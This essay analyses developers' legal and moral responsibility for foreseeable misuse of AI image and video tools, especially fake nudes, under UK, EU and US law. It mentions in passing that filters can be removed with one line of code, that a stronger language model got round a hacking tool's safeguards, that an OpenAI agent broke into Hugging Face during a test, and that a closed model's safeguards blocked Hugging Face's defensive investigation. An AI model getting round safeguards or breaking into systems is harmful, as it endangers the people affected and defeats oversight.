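Section 72 of the same Act covers generators of child sexual abuse images and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in late July 2026. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) criminalises making or adapting something "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, as well as possessing or supplying it. The section has no reasonable-person clause. People who possess or supply a generator can defend themselves by proving that they "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was, but its maker cannot use this defence.

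Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that section 72 is aimed at models optimised for abuse images, and that earlier law did not cover such models. An adapter trained on abuse images clearly fits. The versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 most popular with offenders in 2024 are a harder case, because their makers had trained them on adult pornography and could argue that they had adapted the model for pictures of adults.

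### Foreseeable results without adequate safeguards

The EU's rule demands the most foresight. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban comes from an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

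The Act calls a developer who puts a system on the market a provider. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system whose "intended purpose" is to make the forbidden material. The Act defines this purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. That is very close to a stated purpose. This definition would cover an app like DeepNude, but not one whose maker describes it more carefully.

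A provider can also break the ban without ever mentioning nudity, if all of the following are true:

- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

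When regulators judge the safeguards, they must take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account. The Act defines this as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This definition is partly circular and sets no threshold for how likely the behaviour must be. It also covers harmless departures from the intended purpose. The standard is what a careful provider would have foreseen, regardless of what the actual provider foresaw.

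"Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can get twice, but the word is open to argument. Suppose an image editor produces a fake nude of the person in a photo on 5% of attempts. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one. A provider might say that its system doesn't produce nudes 95% of the time, and a regulator might reply that nearly every persistent user gets one.

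The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and giving people a way to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification. A filter that users can switch off by deleting one line of code would probably be inadequate.

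The law doesn't require safeguards to be perfect. Before the EU settled the final text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, wrote that open-source AI can include safeguards but that nobody can guarantee users won't get around them. The preamble makes some allowance for this. The provider's duty to correct the problem depends on how it released the system, with open-source releases given as an example. A company that published weights might only be able to fix the next version and warn people about the old one.

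The ban does little about private misusers. It covers people who use a system to make the forbidden material, but the Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes anyone acting in "a personal non-professional activity", so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. The ban also doesn't cover fraud, so the provider of a voice cloner would not break it just because swindlers could foreseeably use the cloner to fake a kidnapping.

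### Open-source licences and bare weights

An open-source licence doesn't protect a provider from this ban. The AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not a system that "falls under Article 5 or 50". Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans on practices described in its preamble as "particularly harmful and abusive". If the exemption covered these practices, anyone could make a banned undressing tool lawful by releasing it under an open-source licence.

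The law is less clear when a developer publishes only a model's weights and other people fine-tune them. The ban in Article 5 applies to AI *systems*, and the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI *model* as something that others can integrate into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". EUbusiness reports that European Commission guidelines treat some image and video generators as general-purpose models if training them took more than 10²³ calculations. A developer that publishes only the weights of such a model could argue that the ban applies to whoever builds an app from it. This argument is weaker if the developer also supplies a ready-to-run program.

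The Act doesn't define "significant technical modification" either. Training new networks on nude photos, as DeepNude's maker did, is almost certainly significant, while deleting a line of code to switch off a filter probably isn't. Many abusive versions of Stable Diffusion fall in between. Loading somebody else's adapter takes a few clicks, and hobbyists can train their own at home. A court could treat this as significant because it changes the weights the model uses, or as insignificant because hobbyists do it every day.

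The ban may not apply to hobbyists who share models. Supplying a system counts as placing it on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", though the download can be free. Alibaba's free video models probably meet that condition, while an amateur's adapter may not. The Act also exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". A "research purposes only" label might help a developer claim this exemption, but the claim would be hard to sustain if the developer also recommends the model to artists.

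### General liability for what other people do

Where no special rule applies, an American victim could sue a developer for negligence. The details differ between states, but the victim would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as the real cause of the harm, which protects whoever supplied the means. They are less likely to do so if the risk of that crime is what made the supplier's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives copies of a house key to anyone who asks may still be liable if a burglar uses one.

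A victim could argue that releasing an image editor that undresses people is careless for the same reason. The developer could reply that it had no connection with the victim or the person who misused the tool, and that this person could have used another tool. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to free model downloads. The victim would also usually need to identify the tool, which is rarely easy.

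American copyright law has clearer precedents on supplying a tool that others misuse. They apply only to copyright, but courts may borrow their reasoning. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, although many customers used it to copy television programmes, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, before Sandra Day O'Connor changed her mind.

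Sony escaped liability even though the lower court had found that infringement was the Betamax's most conspicuous or major use. The same reasoning would protect a face-swapper that people used mainly for abuse, provided it also had substantial lawful uses.

The Court limited this protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. It held that a company could be liable if it promoted its product for infringement, even if the product also had lawful uses. The companies in that case had advertised to users of earlier piracy services, had not tried to filter out pirated files, and earned more as use of the software grew. But the Court said that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself. DeepFaceLab's links to a pornography site resemble the evidence of promotion in *Grokster*, but faceswap's lack of a filter, taken alone, does not.

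On 25 March 2026, the Court narrowed liability further. Sony Music and other copyright owners had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated music. Cox had received 163,148 infringement notices over about two years and had cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' piracy. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". To prove that intent, a copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it; "mere knowledge" that people will infringe is not enough.

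Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this rule too narrow. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from what the defendant knew. Her example was a person who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. She agreed that Cox was not liable, because the music companies could not prove that Cox intended to help the pirates. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to cite the decision too. But the decision doesn't settle negligence claims, where a victim need not prove that the developer intended harm.

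The EU is also changing its general liability rules with a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers don't owe compensation under it, but a company that builds their code into a paid app can be liable for defects in it. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. A woman humiliated by a fake nude would have no claim under it unless she had suffered one of these harms.

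### One image editor under four tests

Suppose a small London company publishes an image editor called Retouch. It releases the weights and a simple program with an upload box and a text box, under a licence that allows any use. In the README, the company describes Retouch as "a general-purpose image editor for photographers". A filter blocks nudity, but users can remove it by deleting one line of code. Without the filter, Retouch produces a nude image of the person in 60 of 100 test photos. The company has never advertised this. People download Retouch in Britain, the EU and Tennessee.

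| Test | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose or function (Tennessee) | Not liable, because Retouch edits pictures of anyone | Publishing a version trained on one named person without permission |
| Reasonable person's view (UK, section 99) | Probably no offence | Example pictures or links that point users towards undressing people |
| Foreseeable result without adequate safeguards (EU) | Probably banned | A model that can't undress people without significant modification |
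| General liability (US) | Not liable for users' copyright infringement; negligence unsettled | For copyright, promoting infringement; for negligence, a court ruling on open models |

The README probably protects Retouch in England because nothing else about the tool contradicts it, but it doesn't help in the EU because the company could have found the problem by deleting one line and running 100 tests.

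Suppose instead that the company had removed nude pictures from the training data, and Retouch produced no fake nudes in the same tests. A stranger then trains an adapter on pornography, advertises it for undressing people, and posts it online. Anyone who loads it again gets 60 fake nudes out of 100. In England, the stranger has probably committed the offence by making and supplying the adapter, and the company can cite the removal of those pictures as a reasonable step. In the EU, the company's position depends on whether loading a stranger's adapter counts as significant technical modification.

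Evidence of demand could also change the results. Suppose that before releasing Retouch, the company ran a public demo and found, as AI Forensics did with its own, that most requests were to undress or sexualise someone. If it released the original version anyway, an English jury could treat the demo as one of the circumstances, and the company would find it harder to say that Retouch was simply for photographers. A victim suing for negligence in the United States could use the same finding to prove that the company had expected the abuse. The result in Tennessee would not change, because Retouch would still not be a tool for producing any particular person's likeness.

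## Which standard of foresight is reasonable?

Developers should answer for specific kinds of misuse that a careful person would have thought likely, if they could have reduced that misuse with modest effort or expense. People who reject this reasonable-care standard usually think developers should answer only for what they intended, only once they know of misuse, or for all the harm that follows. "Answering for" misuse can mean deserving blame for it or having to pay for it, and the same standard may not suit both.

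### The reasoning behind each standard

The intent standard's premises are that people deserve blame only for what they choose, and that someone who releases a general tool chooses the release, not what strangers do with it. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) similarly argues that open developers should not be liable for misuse that their models "do not encourage". The first premise is too narrow. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of someone who throws a rock at another person's head. The thrower can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will probably happen.

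Supporters of the knowledge standard add that a developer who learns of abuse and keeps supplying the tool unchanged has accepted it. That is plausible, but they excuse everything before the discovery, which rewards developers for not looking. One leader of the face-swapping project, for example, tried not to read the parts of crash logs that revealed pornography. With open weights, the duty also begins too late, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The standard suits hosting platforms better, since they can delete a file the day they learn about it.

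The reasonable-care standard is based on the premise that people who create a risk for others owe them some care. The test is what a careful person would have expected, since otherwise carelessness would be an excuse. The duty covers only misuse that the developer could have reduced, because nobody can owe the impossible, and the precaution must be worth the burden. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a well-known but disputed formula for negligence, P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the harm, and B is the burden of avoiding it.

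A precaution that works only sometimes can still pass this test. Suppose people would use a face-swapper to make fake nudes of 200 women in a year, and a nudity check that takes two days to write would protect 20 of them. The other 180 would still be harmed, but David Widder, who led the interviews with face-swap developers, said on an Open Source Initiative podcast that stopping even 10% of harmful uses matters a great deal to the people spared.

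The all-harm standard is the most demanding. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's version. Many small, morally neutral actions can together cause serious harm, so Floridi by default assigns full moral responsibility to everyone who contributed, whatever they intended. Other considerations can override this default.

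Happe and colleagues test the idea on an imaginary AI hacking tool. Its maker builds in the best safeguards available, but someone later connects the tool to a more capable language model, which gets around them in a way nobody could have anticipated. Blaming the maker would mean holding them accountable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent at the time. The all-harm standard works better as a rule about compensation, because a victim needs help whether or not anyone was careless. But companies usually cover such costs by raising prices, which the maker of a free tool can't do.

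### Three releases compared

Three hypothetical developers release AI tools without wanting anyone to abuse them, but people later use all three tools to make NCII. A hobbyist who hopes people will make comedy clips publishes a face-swapper that needs one photo and has no nudity check. A university group publishes a general method for turning one kind of picture into another, at a time when nobody is known to have used such methods for sexual fakes. A large company trains a video model on web videos that include pornography, then publishes its weights in 2025 without ever testing it for sexual content.

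| Standard | What the hobbyist answers for | What the university group answers for | What the company answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Knowledge | Abuse after she hears of it | Abuse after the group hears of it | Abuse after the company hears of it |
| Reasonable care | Abuse that a simple check would have prevented | Nothing at first | Abuse that filtering and testing would have prevented |
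| All harm | Every fake, including those made with forks | Every fake, including those from an app that strangers built | Every fake, including those made with adapters |

The intent and all-harm standards treat the three developers alike, although the company had far more evidence and money than the others. Under the knowledge standard, a company that never looks for abuse could bear less responsibility than a hobbyist who reads her users' forum.

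Under the reasonable-care standard, each developer's responsibility depends on what they could have known and done. The hobbyist could have looked up what happened to earlier face-swappers and added a check in a weekend, but she is not responsible if a skilled programmer removes it. The university group had no such precedent. If it published an improved version after DeepNude appeared in 2019, though, the risk would be specific enough to call for at least a warning.

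The company had the history of Stable Diffusion to learn from. Besides filtering the data, it could have tried to suppress sexual content after training. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that let image models resist up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual pictures while still learning from harmless ones. They acknowledge that most such methods are brittle, so the company would be responsible for not trying, but not for every user who undid its safeguards.

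These cases support the reasonable-care standard only if the three developers deserve different treatment. Someone who thinks blame depends only on intention would see no reason to treat them differently.

### "It's just a tool"

Many developers think they should be no more to blame for misuse of their work than a hammer manufacturer is for an assault. In *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, Ehmke calls this the "Tech is Just a Hammer" argument and asks whether it is a comforting fiction. Widder replied on the podcast that design makes some uses easy and others hard. You can throw a gun like a frisbee, and you could kill someone with a frisbee, but neither object is well suited to that use.

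Trusilo and Danks reply that developers are responsible for uses they could reasonably foresee, including military uses of almost any civilian AI. They cite the company Palantir's demonstration of a battlefield assistant that used an adapted language model from EleutherAI. But foreseeability can't be the only standard, because a hammer manufacturer can foresee that someone will eventually use a hammer as a weapon.

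A better reply is that developers can often reduce the misuse. Nobody can make a hammer that drives nails but can't injure people, whereas a company can leave pornography out of a video model's training data. If a developer has no comparable way to make a tool safer, and most people use the tool harmlessly, the hammer comparison is a fairly good defence.

### The user's free choice

Developers can also argue that only the person who makes a fake nude is responsible for it. The legal scholar Glanville Williams defended the general principle behind this argument, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains, they held that when a person's act is "free, deliberate and informed", people who acted earlier are not normally responsible for causing the result. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this principle when it ruled that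 a heroin supplier had not caused the death of a man who died after injecting the drug, because the man had chosen to inject it.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that courts don't apply the principle consistently. For example, if a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer carelessly shoots the hostage, the gunman can still be responsible for the death, even though the officer chose to fire. The article proposes weighing several factors instead, including whether the first person could have foreseen what the second would do.

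The gunman is a poor model for most developers, since he was already committing a serious crime and they are usually publishing something useful. But his case shows that two people can be responsible for the same harm. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate may deserve most of the blame, while the developer is still responsible for leaving out an easy check. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foreseeing a general class of failures can help establish a duty of care, but argues that this doesn't settle how much each party is at fault.

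Even a developer who uses the free-choice defence may have to prove that it took care. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer who blames a user for jailbreaking a model would need to identify the user, prove the jailbreak, and possibly show that the safeguards were sufficient. Developers of open models could rarely identify the user.

### "Someone else would have released it"

In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) replies that someone else might not do the work. Few people have the necessary skills, finding a replacement may take a long time, and the opportunity to do harm may have passed by then. Widder adds that open-source projects are short of volunteers, so losing one can slow the work.

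How much harm withholding a tool could prevent depends on how soon a rival could release a similar one. If the tool would lead to the abuse of 100 people a month and nobody else could release one like it for six months, withholding it could spare 600 people. If a rival will release one next week, withholding it could spare about 25.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives two further replies. The first is that integrity gives people a reason not to build something they think is wrong, even if somebody else will build it. The second is that a company's release puts pressure on its competitors to do the same, and each company can then point to the others as proof that release was inevitable.

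Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models can reduce total harm even if determined people get past them. They are responding to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that such safeguards are pointless because unsafe models are already available. They cite research on digital piracy, including a study in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They expect obstacles to work particularly well against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because many of the people who make it are teenagers with little technical skill.

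They also argue that early decisions influence what people use for years. LAION released a cleaned version of its image collection in August 2024, but models trained on the original are still in common use.

The piracy evidence is only indirect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. Someone who wants one might give up or might search harder. Stable Diffusion 2 shows how users can avoid a safeguard by staying with an older model. But safeguards on new models can still be useful, because a copy of Stable Diffusion from 2022 can't produce the videos that a new model can.

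### Defensive research and small developers

The best case for openness comes from computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how security researchers have defended encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use both, but the functions that hide them also protect dissidents, journalists and victims. Researchers also need to study such tools to understand and reduce their harms. The security community has overwhelmingly supported developing them.

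Tor's developers could easily foresee that criminals would use it, so the all-harm standard would have given them a strong reason not to release it. Under the reasonable-care standard they have a good defence, because no precaution, modest or otherwise, would expose drug dealers and still protect dissidents.

Rules meant to prevent misuse have also hindered defenders. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, added intrusion software to their control list. Happe and colleagues report that the controls interfered with ordinary security work, such as telling colleagues abroad about a flaw. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the members narrowed it. More recently, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with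 a closed model from Anthropic, but its safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open-weight model.

Hall and colleagues say the comparison between AI and privacy tools is limited and depends on context. Security researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw privately and delay publishing the details to allow time for a fix. A developer can't fix model weights that other people have already downloaded.

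Some AI tools also resemble Tor more than others. A video model can still make adverts and cartoons if its developer removes pornography from the training data. But a face-swapper does the same thing to a consenting actor as to a stranger, so its developer has fewer options. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that consensual sexual images require almost the same abilities as NCII, and that some countries may protect them as free expression. The loss to lawful users is therefore part of the burden, B, in judging whether a filter is worthwhile.

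Small developers have a different worry, which is legal uncertainty. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* warns that it could damage a fragile open-source community, and argues that safety practices should stay voluntary. A short, definite list of duties would reduce the uncertainty, but a hobbyist who followed it might still be unable to afford a lawyer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that companies in a private oversight scheme could be immune from negligence and similar claims over users' misuse, or that courts could presume they had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption seems better because it protects careful developers without blocking every claim against reckless ones. It would need to cover hobbyists too, since they can least afford a lawsuit.

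### How much to ask, and of whom

Developers with more skill and money should have greater duties. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American law expects people with superior skills to take correspondingly greater care, so a professional developer should behave like a prudent expert. Kamachee and colleagues point out that some precautions, such as staged release, are harder for academics and small developers. A hobbyist can reasonably skip a test that costs a million dollars. Cost is a weaker excuse if she has good reason to think her tool could kill people, because she can always choose not to publish it.

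The duty should also depend on how specific the forecast is. A developer who expects boys to make fake nudes of classmates can add a nudity check. But the forecast that someone may use a model in a war is true of almost every general model, and a developer can't tell from it what to change.

More severe harms justify precautions at lower probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of harming 100 people and a one-in-1,000 chance of harming 10,000 both amount to ten expected victims, so a standard based on expected harm justifies the same effort against each. But developers have much less evidence about rare disasters, and an error that is small in absolute terms can change the answer greatly. If the true chance of the larger harm were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the expected number of victims would be 0.1 instead of ten.

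The reasonable standard also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. A company can correct its mistakes later only if it keeps the model on its own servers, so the same model may need much more testing before release as a download than as a hosted demo.

Finally, people at different points in the chain know and control different things.

| Role | What they can usually foresee | What they could reasonably do |
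|---|---|---|
| Author of a method | Broad kinds of use | Name any direct route to serious harm |
| Developer of a model | What the model makes, before and after simple changes | Filter the data, test modified copies, and publish the results |
| Maker of an adapter | The exact person or content it will depict | Get consent before imitating anyone |
| Host | What users upload, search for and report | Test popular demos, act on reports, and block known copies |

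The maker of an adapter often has the least money but the most specific knowledge. Someone who trains a model on 20 photos of an actress knows whom it could harm and needs no technical skill to ask for her consent.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open developers would find it very hard, or impossible, to take responsibility for how others use their models. They ask developers to state which safeguards they have applied and which they are leaving to the next person, so that neither assumes the other has done the work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that governments could issue voluntary guidance for original developers and those who modify their models, and encourage hosts to adopt guidance too. Courts might then refer to it when deciding what reasonable care required.

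### What a developer could be asked to do

Before release, a developer could write and date a one-page forecast of the most likely misuses, how many people could carry them out, the probable victims, and who might make the tool easier to use. Hall and colleagues recommend that developers also follow security engineers in stating what a system does *not* protect against. For example, the developer of a face-swapping tool could write that its nudity check stops casual users but that a programmer can remove it.

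The developer would then test the misuse at the top of the list. Trusilo and Danks propose giving a system to both novices and experts and comparing what they achieve. They had military planning in mind, but the comparison would also show how much skill a face-swapping tool requires.

After release, developers of hosted models can monitor requests, but those who publish weights have to rely on public evidence, such as the names of forks, questions on forums and reports from victims. Trusilo and Danks also suggest hiding a watermark in the weights so that investigators who obtain an abusive model can trace it to its source. They knew of no such watermark in 2024 but saw no obvious technical barrier to one.

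A year later, the developer would publish the forecast with an account of what happened, leaving out details that would help abusers. All this might take a hobbyist a few days. It would also give researchers the dated predictions they need to find out how well developers foresee misuse.

Developers have a reason not to record their forecasts of misuse. *Operational Agency* notes that victims can use a company's internal safety reports in court as proof that it foresaw the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to write nothing down. Kamachee and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which developers who disclose more attract more criticism. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by having courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it recorded its forecasts honestly and acted on them, and treat the absence of any record as evidence of carelessness.

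### Where informed people still disagree

Some of the disagreement is about whether precautions work. Kamachee and colleagues think obstacles prevent a worthwhile amount of abuse, whereas some of the face-swap developers expected a filter to drive users to a fork with no rules. Researchers could test this by measuring the use of a tool and its main alternatives before and after a restriction.

There is also disagreement about how much harm compulsory precautions would do. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* opposes regulating open development, while Kamachee and colleagues, who also value open models, see liability as a useful incentive. Since 2025, Arkansas's attorney general has been able to sue developers of image generators used for deepfakes if they lacked reasonable safeguards. If small developers there stop publishing harmless tools, critics' fears about compulsory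 precautions will look more justified.

The disagreement about free choice is harder to resolve with evidence. A follower of Williams could accept that a developer expected abuse, that an easily added filter would have prevented some of it, and that nobody else would have released the tool, but still hold that only the abuser caused the harm. Supporters of the reasonable-care standard think that anyone who supplies a tool owes some protection to the people others will predictably use it to hurt.
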